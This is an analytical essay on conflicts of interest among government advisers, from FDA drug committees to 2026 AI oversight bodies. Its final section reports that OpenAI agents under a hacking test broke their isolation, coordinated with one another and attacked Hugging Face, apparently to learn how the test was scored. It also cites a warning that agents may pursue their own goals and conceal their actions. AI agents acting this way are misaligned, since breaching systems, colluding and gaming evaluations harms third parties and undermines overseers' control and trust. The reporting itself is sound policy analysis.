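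The best-known example is a 2005 meeting on the safety of three COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller. Members who had received consulting fees from the manufacturers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members' votes, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs from the market. The meeting is well known because the gap was so large, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens.

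### Votes on American drug committees

In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) looked for a general pattern in the transcripts of 221 FDA advisory meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant declared a conflict of interest. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had already threatened to sue the FDA over its disclosure rules and later objected to Moncef Slaoui's contract.

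Only 76 meetings included a suitable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. For the main comparison, the team calculated how often members with and without company ties voted for the drug at each meeting, then pooled the results. They compared members within meetings because a good drug wins votes from both groups. Members with any company tie were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug. Removing their votes would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have reversed the result at any.

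The FDA disputed the interpretation and paid a consultancy to extend the study. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) added meetings up to early 2008, including some on vaccines and medical devices. The table shows how likely members with ties were to vote for a product, compared with members without ties. A value of 1 means no difference, and the brackets give the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data.

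| Member's tie | Lurie and colleagues, 2001–04 | Ackerley and colleagues, 2001–08 |
|---|---|---|
| To the product's maker | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) |
| To a competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | 1.13 (0.98–1.29) |
| To either | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | 1.07 (0.95–1.21) |

In the larger sample every range includes 1, so chance could explain all three results. Leaving out conflicted voters would have changed seven of 139 outcomes, six of them by making or breaking a tie. The seventh, a 9–6 vote in 2007 for giving the nasal flu vaccine FluMist to young children, would have gone the other way.

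Members who took money from a rival company tended to vote for the drug, though they might be expected to want it to fail. The FDA took this as evidence that financial interests do not taint votes. Lurie's team suggested instead that a tie to any drug company may indicate a generally favourable attitude to the industry. This is close to what Buiter called cognitive capture, and a rule covering only stakes in the product under review would not address it. The low figures for ties to the maker do not show that those ties are harmless, because Lurie had only 11 meetings with such ties to analyse and the FDA may have screened out the members with the strongest ties before they could vote.

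### Ties to one firm and ties to several

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings over 15 years. She separated members whose only ties were to the sponsor (the company whose drug was under review) from members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors.

Members tied only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour compared with members without ties. If members without ties voted yes 60% of the time, members tied only to the sponsor would do so about 69% of the time. For members who served on advisory boards solely for the sponsor, the odds ratio was 4.97, which would correspond to voting yes 88% of the time. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had an odds ratio of 1.16, too close to 1 to distinguish them from members without ties.

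An adviser paid by one company gains if that company succeeds, while one paid by three rivals has less reason to care which of them wins. But a company is also likely to choose doctors who already think well of its drug, and they might have voted yes without being paid. The study also does not prove that mixed ties are harmless, because 1.16 is not far below 1.49. Pham-Kanter still thought the distinction between single and mixed ties was useful to regulators. If they simply count ties, she told Relias Media, "We will lose some good along with the bad".

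Pham-Kanter's result concerns individuals who each have ties to several companies, so it does not apply to a government panel with one employee from each of four rival firms. Each person on that panel has an exclusive tie, the kind that went with favourable votes. Their biases may offset one another if the question is whose product to buy, but not if the answer affects all four firms alike, such as whether to publicise a fault that their products share. AIG's counterparties were rivals too, yet almost none of those that the New York Fed telephoned offered a discount. Consultants who have worked for several firms fit the finding better, though they are likely to know less about what any one firm is doing now.

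### Recusal and what exclusion costs

Recounting votes without the conflicted members is a rough test of what recusal would achieve, and it changed few results. But the recount relies on the assumption that the other members would have voted the same way in their absence, although a respected specialist also persuades colleagues. Lurie's team looked for this influence by checking whether committees with a higher share of conflicted members voted more favourably, and found no relationship.

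The FDA seldom used recusal. Lurie's sample included 22 recusals, about 1% of committee members' appearances. The GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) examined 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids, held between 2018 and 2025. In 15 of 496 invitations, the member withdrew or the FDA excluded them. The agency also gave a waiver to one member who owned shares in two competing firms, and seven times it let members attend although someone might question their impartiality. These counts do not show whether recusal improved the advice. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the FDA applies its rules consistently, because it withdrew its guidance on how it identifies financial conflicts in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026.

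Congress created a better test in 2007 by capping the number of waivers the FDA could grant, a cap it removed in 2012. Cooper and Golec (2019) found that the law led to a sharp fall in members' average expertise and an unintended rise in votes for approval. In an earlier report, they had warned that less expert members might misread the data and recommend unsafe or ineffective drugs. Their warning is plausible, but differences in votes before and after the law can also reflect changes in the drugs under review.

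That earlier report, Golec's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2015), found that members with ties were about 40% less likely than others to disagree with the FDA when it approved a drug. Golec treated the FDA's decision as a benchmark of good judgment. But the FDA considers the committee's vote before deciding, and a member who voted for every drug would never disagree with an approval. The report came from a George Mason University institute whose board of overseers included a Pfizer lawyer.

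The conference paper *Experts and Financial Ties* (Kyle and Camara, 2016) found evidence of both bias and skill. Committee members with industry ties published more and won more federal research grants. In the paper's statistical model of voting, the ties are associated with greater skill and a higher probability of voting for a drug. The model also suggests that removing the ties would change that probability only slightly. If so, a committee that excluded these members would lose knowledge and remove little bias.

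How much knowledge a committee loses by excluding conflicted experts depends on the field. McComas (2005), in *Conflicted scientists*, notes that the rules often disqualify the people with the most experience of a product. Owners of blood banks, for instance, do not generally sit on the FDA's blood products committee. A 2005 meeting on the heart risks of the diabetes drug muraglitazar had no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. Yet seven of the 16 committees in Lurie's study had conflicts in at most 20% of appearances, so in some fields the FDA could find enough experts without conflicts.

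### Witnesses with ties

*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether members' ties affected their votes. The clearest evidence of slanted advice concerns speakers at the committees' public hearings, who have no vote. Speakers with financial ties had between 3 and 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony.

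According to Mass General Brigham's *Positive Experiences, Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings*, 43% of public speakers at 161 meetings between 2015 and 2023 reported a conflict of interest. Companies sometimes pay for patients to travel to a hearing. Patients whom a drug has helped would praise it anyway, so the money may not change what they say, but it does change who speaks. A committee can therefore be misled even when every witness is sincere, which is a reason to seek out witnesses as well as to check the ones who volunteer.

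Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, argue that the FDA has paid less attention to committee members whose advocacy groups take drug-company money than to scientists with their own industry ties.

### What disclosure does to advice

Registers of interests rest on the idea that people who know about an adviser's interest will discount the advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with about 150 students. Listeners earned more for accurately guessing the value of the coins in a jar, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers could examine the jar closely, and each sent a listener a suggested value. Some advisers earned more if the listener guessed accurately, while others earned more if the listener guessed high, and only some of the second group's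 listeners were told this.

Advisers with a reason to be accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers with a reason to push the guess up suggested about $20 when the listener did not know of their incentive, and about $24 when the listener did. The listeners' average guesses in the three groups were about $14, $17 and $18. Listeners who knew about the conflict guessed about $6 below the suggestion, compared with just over $3 for those who did not know. Disclosure raised the suggestions by more than it increased the discount, so it left the guesses further from those of listeners whose advisers had a reason to be accurate.

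Cain and colleagues argue that advisers exaggerated more after disclosure because they expected listeners to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate, and because they felt less guilty once the listener had been warned. In his doctoral dissertation, Cain explains why listeners correct too little. Many people think of a conflict of interest as deliberate dishonesty, so they trust an adviser who seems honest, although much bias is unconscious. People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In one experiment he describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, then guessed the year of Attila the Hun's defeat. Their guesses were pulled towards that irrelevant number.

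Disclosure's effect on advisers has held up better than its effect on listeners. In a second study by the same team, published in 2011, advisers recommended house prices to people with less information. Sunita Sah repeated its main experiment, and FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a database of replications, records her attempt as successful. Disclosure again made the advice more biased, but she found little or no evidence that it changed listeners' accuracy or how far they discounted the advice.

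Disclosure can also improve advice. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers thought their profession put clients first and increased it where they thought self-interest was normal. This suggests disclosure would help in professions with a strong ethic of service, such as medicine. Cain and Banker (2020) doubt that the encouraging experiments apply to real medicine, because those experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying, whereas doctors' bias is often unintentional.

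Disclosure may also have unintended effects. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports four experiments in which disclosure lowered trust in the advice but could make people reluctant to reject it, because a refusal might look like an accusation. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that blog readers could take a disclosure as a sign that the writer was an expert. An official who learns that an adviser works for the firm in trouble could easily make the same inference, and the adviser may in fact be an expert.

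Specialists with time to read the evidence do not necessarily use disclosures either. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial at a medical journal with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts, reported in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*. Reviewers who saw the authors' conflict-of-interest declarations rated the papers' quality no differently from those who did not.

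Publishing advisers' interests may still affect which ties they accept, though the evidence on doctors is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites research on US states that published drug companies' payments to doctors. Payments fell for doctors who had taken less than $100 but rose for those who had taken more. A register may therefore deter people with minor ties but do little about those with the largest.

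### Staff who move between industry and regulators

In a 2018 working paper, *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied whether US patent examiners go easy on firms that may later employ them. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. The resulting patents were of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

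Government lawyers seem to have behaved differently. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, through 284 civil cases over misleading accounts. Their results mostly supported the idea that lawyers who want a private-sector job show their skill by enforcing the law vigorously, though they found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. Law firms value tough opponents, while companies applying for patents have more use for friendly examiners. The effect of a future job may therefore depend on what the employer values, and someone on secondment from a firm already knows who that employer will be.

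In studies of people moving in the other direction, from industry into government, it is hard to separate favouritism from competence. Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser, in *The Value of the Revolving Door* (2014), found that when presidents nominated people from a company to senior posts at the US Defense Department, the company's share price rose but those of close competitors did not. Like the study of Geithner's contacts, this measures what investors expected rather than what the officials did. Investors may have expected favours, or only a department that understood the company's products.

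### From drug committees to emergencies

None of the voting studies measured what happens when employees vote on their employer's product. The FDA's industry representatives have no vote, and Lurie's team left them out. During the period he studied, the agency also automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, invested in an affected company. These studies therefore found modest biases only after the FDA had excluded the people with the strongest interests. An emergency body that lets a firm's staff vote should not expect bias that small.

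FDA committees also have advantages that an emergency body lacks. Members know the question in advance, and the FDA's own scientists have examined the company's data. The agency can look for a replacement when someone withdraws, whereas ministers who exclude the only available valuation expert at short notice may have nobody else to call. The agency also makes the final decision and can overrule the vote. Because votes capture only the last stage of the advice, the studies could not count options that experts had kept off the list.

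The disclosure experiments are closer to an emergency in some respects, because the adviser and listener were strangers, the listener knew much less, and there was no time to learn from mistakes. Officials have more at stake than students guessing the value of coins, and they can ask further questions or call a second expert if one is available. A slanted vote on an FDA committee is one of about a dozen, but an emergency body may have only one or two people who understand what has failed.

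## Who sits on government AI bodies in 2026

Researchers could study American drug committees because the FDA records who sat on them, what they declared and how they voted. Government AI bodies are newer, and most publish much less. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so most people who have trained one at full scale work for those companies or used to. Since 2023 governments have tried to recruit some of that expertise, under rules that range from banning any tie to a developer to giving a developer's own executive a seat. Nobody designed these bodies purely for emergencies, but ministers would call their members and staff first in one.

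### An investor in charge of Britain's taskforce

In June 2023 the British government put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of a new taskforce on the most capable AI models, soon known as the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce and gave Hogarth an initial £100 million and direct access to the prime minister. He had invested in more than 50 AI companies, including Anthropic, the maker of Claude. In April 2023 he had warned in the *Financial Times* that companies were racing to build "God-like AI" with too little oversight.

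To take the job, Hogarth had to sell his personal stakes in companies that build such models, or safety tools for them, and stay out of decisions that affected his other investments. These terms were stricter than Slaoui's at Warp Speed, which let him keep his GSK shares. Appointing Hogarth gave the government someone who could recruit researchers unlikely to answer a civil service advertisement. By the autumn the taskforce's advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, the world's most cited computer scientist, and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher.

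Divestment has since become much more expensive. In mid-2023 investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion. According to Dnews' *Περιστρεφόμενες θύρες* ("Revolving doors"), a Greek report from September 2026, a stock market flotation could now value it at $2 trillion. An employee who had to sell their shares before joining an emergency body might give up a fortune, and might not be free to sell at all if the company were still private.

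In October 2023, just before the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations, including the Trades Union Congress, wrote an open letter to the prime minister. They said the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, while the companies building the systems were helping to shape the rules. The same complaint fitted the taskforce, whose advisory board had AI researchers, security officials and a senior doctor but nobody from a union or a civil rights group. Hogarth could not have met this objection by selling shares, because the organisations were worried about which dangers the government would notice.

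### The AI Security Institute's staff

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and took its present name, the AI Security Institute (AISI), in February 2025. It tests advanced models, often before release, and researches ways to make them safer. It recruits heavily from AI developers. Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. In 2025 Leung also became the prime minister's AI adviser.

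AISI has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, far above normal civil service pay but a fraction of what developers offer leading researchers in salary and shares. Staff therefore have a reason to think about their next employer. Research on patent examiners suggests this could make them lenient, while research on securities lawyers suggests it could make them stricter. AI testers may be more like the lawyers, because developers' safety teams want people who are good at finding faults, but nobody has measured this.

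The civil service rules on shares apply to AISI's staff, as they do to the chief scientific adviser, but most of the staff's declarations are not public. Outsiders therefore have to trust that no staff member is testing a model built by a company in which that person still owns shares.

AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under human control. Its backers at its 2025 launch included Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. In a newsletter article, *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) traces Bengio's positions around the project. In April 2025 the government announced that it would award a £720,000 contract, without competition, to Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded. The government cited his role as chair of the International AI Safety Report, which it had commissioned. He also joined the Alignment Project's advisory board and leads a project it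 funds.

Kahl argues that officials may have managed each of these roles properly without anyone checking how they fit together. The overlap does not show that Bengio influenced any award, and he is a prominent critic of the developers. Any pressure the arrangement creates would be to stay on good terms with the government, and it would not appear in a register limited to company ties.

### Matt Clifford at ARIA and Anthropic

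Matt Clifford, a technology investor, advised two prime ministers on AI, wrote the government's AI action plan and sat on the taskforce's advisory board. He was the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. On 2 September 2026, about a year after he left Downing Street, Anthropic announced that he would lead its work with governments outside the United States. He planned to remain ARIA's chair.

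Two days later Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the plan "a clear conflict of interest", since much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. She asked how officials had assessed the conflict, what would stop valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to manage.

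The science minister, Chris McDonald, replied on 18 September. Officials had learned of the job on 31 July and assessed it under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, according to McDonald (2026). In August the interim head of his department agreed terms under which Clifford would withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use ARIA's information to the company's advantage. Clifford decided to step down on 6 September. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quotes him as saying he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work.

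Stan (2026) summed up the affair in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* with the line "The safeguards lasted five days." The five days run from the public announcement. Officials had been content with the same terms for weeks, so the terms failed only when people outside the department learned that Clifford needed them.

McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor, under tighter conditions:

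- He had to withdraw from any discussion that could influence the AI sector in ways that disproportionately benefited Anthropic.
- ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic.
- He could not use the chair to help Anthropic's fundraising or public profile.
- ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

These conditions are more specific than most of the arrangements governments made for their pandemic advisers. If he had stayed for years, withdrawing whenever ARIA discussed AI would have kept him out of much of its business, and withdrawing less often would have let him hear about research that Anthropic's rivals could not hear about. McDonald said officials would look for ways to strengthen the department's procedures, but he did not answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too serious for recusal. The European Medicines Agency has answered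 it by banning current drug company employees.

Clifford defended his move by arguing that companies and governments will make the most important decisions about AI together. He said countries want real control over the technology and his job is to make Anthropic a partner in that. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, replied that someone who takes inside knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government gives it an enormous advantage. The conditions at ARIA required Clifford to keep sensitive government information confidential, but he still knows how ministers think and whom they trust.

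His move is part of a pattern. Dnews lists the former prime minister Rishi Sunak, who advises Microsoft and Anthropic, and the former chancellor George Osborne, who joined OpenAI. In an AI emergency, the developer's representative might be a minister's former colleague.

### David Sacks and his waivers

President Trump began his second term with a venture capitalist, David Sacks, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks served as a "special government employee", a temporary status that lets someone work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep an outside job. He kept working at his investment firm, Craft Ventures.

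Unlike Slaoui, who was a contractor, Sacks came under the federal ethics law. The law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own holdings, but the government can waive the ban if it judges the interest too small to affect their work. The White House gave Sacks two waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency in March and one for AI in June. According to the first, he and his firm had already sold more than $200 million of digital assets. In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that he still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules and that the job had cost him money.

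Sacks's waivers were more open than Paulson's in 2008, but the public learns from a published waiver only that officials have accepted a conflict of interest. Someone with hundreds of AI investments has little to gain from any single one, but he does gain from policies that help the whole industry, and an AI adviser works on such policies.

Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, another investor who advised on AI, left their posts early in 2026. *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report (Independent en Español), contrasts their experience leading technology investments with the technical skill of evaluating AI models. Sacks now sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to the report. He also has a role alongside the new task force.

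### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, using his preferred term for AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. He said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

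Four officials lead it:

- Jay Clayton, the chair, is director of national intelligence. He was a corporate lawyer whose clients in the 2008 crisis included Bear Stearns and Goldman Sachs, and later chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).
- Andrew Ferguson, a lawyer, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law.
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was previously an executive at Uber.
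- Scott Kupor runs the federal government's personnel office. Until 2025 he was managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI and other AI companies.

All four hold posts that need Senate confirmation, so the conflict-of-interest law applies to them in full. None works for an AI developer, but none has worked as an AI researcher either. They will depend on others to explain a failing model, as Treasury officials depended on others to value AIG's assets.

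The White House has published few details of the Force's powers, and the public knows of its charter only through journalists who saw a copy. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, relaying their reports, lists risks to finance, energy, transport, water, farming, emergency services and biosecurity among the charter's subjects. The charter also proposes that the Force consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are external participants. The reports don't explain the terms of that status, so the public does not know whether Sacks must declare his current holdings or leave the room when a company he has invested in comes up.

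Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October. It then had 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

Kupor made the administration's case in a television interview on 12 October, saying that companies must test their products before release and report problems, but "we're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies". Independent auditors could report to company boards, while officials would keep the power to check and enforce, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Democrats in Congress replied that a task force is no substitute for enforceable law. Representative Lori Trahan complained that it lacked a lasting strategy backed by congressional authority.

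Clayton expects the rules for AI to develop through dialogue and has pointed to risk-management models used by the SEC and the Federal Reserve, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. One precedent from finance is a 2004 SEC programme that let the largest US investment banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed, in exchange for supervision they could leave at any time. By the end of September 2008 none of the five banks that joined was still an independent investment bank. The SEC's chairman closed the programme that month and concluded that voluntary regulation did not work.

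From 2009 the Fed took a different approach. It collected detailed data from the banks and, over the following years, built its own models to estimate what each would lose in a severe recession. Banks still supplied the facts, but supervisors no longer had to accept the banks' calculations. This precedent would suit AI far better than the first, though it needs a government body with enough skilled people to build and run the tests. The first could equally be called dialogue, and it is much cheaper.

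### Who will write the risk report

The Force has asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risk covering three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and what the Force calls "model control and accountability".

Presidents usually fill this council with university scientists and a few executives, but the members Trump named in March 2026 were mostly executives and investors. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which develops its own advanced models, and Sergey Brin co-founded Google and is a major shareholder. Jensen Huang and Lisa Su head Nvidia and AMD, which make the chips that AI companies buy, and Larry Ellison's company, Oracle, rents computing power to OpenAI. Marc Andreessen co-founded the firm where Kupor used to work.

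This gives the advisers unusually good access to what the industry knows. Zuckerberg and Brin can find out in an afternoon what their engineers think of a danger, which no professor could do. The council will only advise, and its report will go to four officials without current ties to a developer. A president who wants the companies to carry out the recommendations may also find it useful to have their owners' names on the report.

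The main problem is the third subject, accountability. A report on it will have to discuss who should pay when a company loses control of a model, and several of the advisers own large stakes in companies that might have to pay. Having rivals on the panel does not help much, because Meta, Google and their suppliers would all gain from lighter obligations. Zuckerberg, Brin and Huang also know things about the cyber and biological risks that officials need to hear. The Force could have taken their knowledge as evidence and asked people without such stakes to write the conclusions, which is how the cancer agency IARC treats its Invited Specialists.

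Members of presidential councils normally serve as special government employees. The law lets officials exempt such an adviser from conflict-of-interest rules if the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. Because so many members have potential conflicts, officials would have to exempt many of them or exclude much of the council from the subject Trump wants it to study.

### CAISSI's missing director

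The US government's own testers work at CAISSI, a small centre in the Commerce Department. It could provide the independent check that Kupor described, but its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Staff have left, and it has stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems. Congress began asking why in August 2026. OpenAI has urged the government to give the centre more money and support. It may be sincere, and it may also prefer one federal tester to 50 sets of state rules.

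In April the centre hired a director and dismissed them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now also acting director. The AP gives no reason for the dismissal, but the reason matters. Removing a director over undeclared shares in a developer would enforce a rule on interests, but doing so over unwelcome opinions would pressure successors to avoid findings the government dislikes.

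Two former officials told the AP that a White House office had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. They spoke anonymously to protect former colleagues, so others cannot easily check their account. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. Critics fear political staff could alter or suppress findings that displease the technology industry. Supporters say being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

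A tester whose findings reach the president in an hour is more useful in an emergency than one whose reports wait in a department. But Bingham's direct line to the prime minister came with a written remit and a budget, and auditors reported on her taskforce within months. An informal line leaves no record of what the staff reported or what the White House told them to change. Formal reports to the White House, published after a fixed delay, would keep the speed and create a record.

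Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, argues that appointing Clayton and Michael frames AI safety as a national security matter, to be handled with discretion and secrecy, and gives less weight to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

### Independence in Brussels and at the United Nations

The European Union has the strictest written rules. Its 2024 AI Act creates a scientific panel to advise the European Commission on the most capable models. In 2025, the Commission sought candidates for up to 60 seats. Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and may not take instructions from anyone. They must declare their interests, and the Commission must publish the declarations. The Commission's AI Office must also have procedures to prevent and record conflicts of interest.

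An employee of a developer therefore cannot join, even as one of 60 members. The EU argues that because the panel can trigger enforcement against companies, nobody on it should work for one. As a result, its members may know less about how the newest models behave inside the companies that built them. The Commission can partly make up for this because the Act lets it demand documents and access to models, which a purely advisory body cannot do. Officials must also decide who counts as "independent" in hard cases. Many university researchers have accepted free computing time or grants from developers, as Neil Ferguson's centre at Imperial did from Microsoft and Amazon.

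The United Nations chose a broader membership instead. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions, with backgrounds that include the private sector, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate. The case for this design is that a body advising every country needs members whom every country will listen to, and that people from industry understand the technology. But governments left out rules that would have made the design easier to defend. Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that they could not agree on detailed principles, so the resolution that created the panel did not say how it would set its procedures. In the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, a meeting of all member states decides such rules, including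 those on conflicts of interest.

When the General Assembly appointed the UN Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026, Ukraine objected that the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank (UNRIC, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). The panel named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund created by the founder of eBay. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had given no amounts, conditions or declarations of members' interests, but stressed that this was not evidence of capture.

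They also found that the panel's report relied heavily on figures from developers and people close to them, even though it warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Declaring interests would not have solved this, because a member with no ties to developers would have had to use the same figures.

On 21 September the panel published its assessment of the summer's breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Four days later Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing, OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN had acknowledged conflicts, according to the headline. A shared donor is a weaker tie than a salary, and the donor may have no interest in what the panel concludes. But the UN could have published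 declarations at any time since February, which would have let readers weigh such ties. It confirmed them only after a newspaper had found them, much as the British government did with Vallance's shares.

One member, Joelle Barral, has a much more direct tie, as an executive at Google DeepMind, which competes with OpenAI. At an event on the day the assessment came out, she was asked about former developer staff who had predicted human extinction, and she warned that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that Ressa, who does not work for a developer, made much the same point, so Barral's job need not explain her opinion. The assessment was also hard on the whole industry. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the assessment's gravest concern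 as the possibility that current training methods lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. Google trains agents too, so a captured panel would not have been keen to publish this.

### Who would act in an emergency

Few of these bodies have a defined job once something has gone wrong.

| Body | What it can do in an emergency | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Test a model if the developer gives access, and brief ministers | Ministers, through COBR |
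| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Coordinate departments and receive early warnings from laboratories | The president and the departments |
| CAISSI (US) | Test a model if the developer gives access, and brief the White House | The president and the departments |
| President's science advisers (US) | Give advice | The president |
| EU scientific panel | Send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model | The Commission, which can restrict or withdraw the model |
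| UN scientific panel | Publish an assessment afterwards | Member states |

The Super Intelligence Force comes closest to an emergency body, because Michael is building a system through which laboratories would warn the government of breaches and other failures. For now, its task is to write recommendations. Its leaders would use the powers they already have, such as Clayton's over the intelligence agencies, and the reported charter does not specify which outside experts they would call. The EU panel can only issue warnings, but no other group of independent experts in the table sends its warnings to an authority with legal power over the developer.

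In an AI emergency, Britain would probably rely on COBR and SAGE, as it did for Covid-19, and the experts would probably include AISI staff and people from AI companies. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind took part in SAGE in 2020, when his company had little at stake. SAGE's principles for choosing experts include no test of financial interests, so they would not stop the chief scientific adviser from inviting him to a SAGE meeting on the failure of one of Google DeepMind's own models.

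## What governments learned from AI developers in the incidents of 2026

In the second half of 2026 several governments learned how much they depended on AI developers for facts. OpenAI's models attacked another company, OpenAI reported an incident at an Australian government portal, and AI companies privately told the US government that they had found weaknesses in encryption. Officials needed information that only the developers had, as the Japanese government once had with TEPCO and the US government with BP. Unlike BP, which knew throughout that its well was leaking, OpenAI did not always know what its own systems had done.

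### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July 2026 a large group of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into it during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which worked out on 20 July that they were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

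The victim raised the alarm four days before OpenAI, which had the agents' records. Even if developers had been required to report incidents immediately, OpenAI would have reported nothing in those four days, because it did not yet know it had anything to report.

On 26 August OpenAI published its report alongside investigations by two non-profits, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. METR examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning and counted about 1,200 agents. They were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored, and less to steal the answers.

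Hugging Face could tell that someone had broken in, but it could not have learned the motive from its own systems. Officials need to know the motive early, because a foreign state, a criminal gang and a test gone wrong call for different responses. The evidence of the motive was in OpenAI's records, and the detailed public account came more than five weeks after OpenAI identified its agents. METR's involvement makes that account much more credible than OpenAI's word alone, but an outside investigator can only read the records it is given and may not be able to tell whether any are missing.

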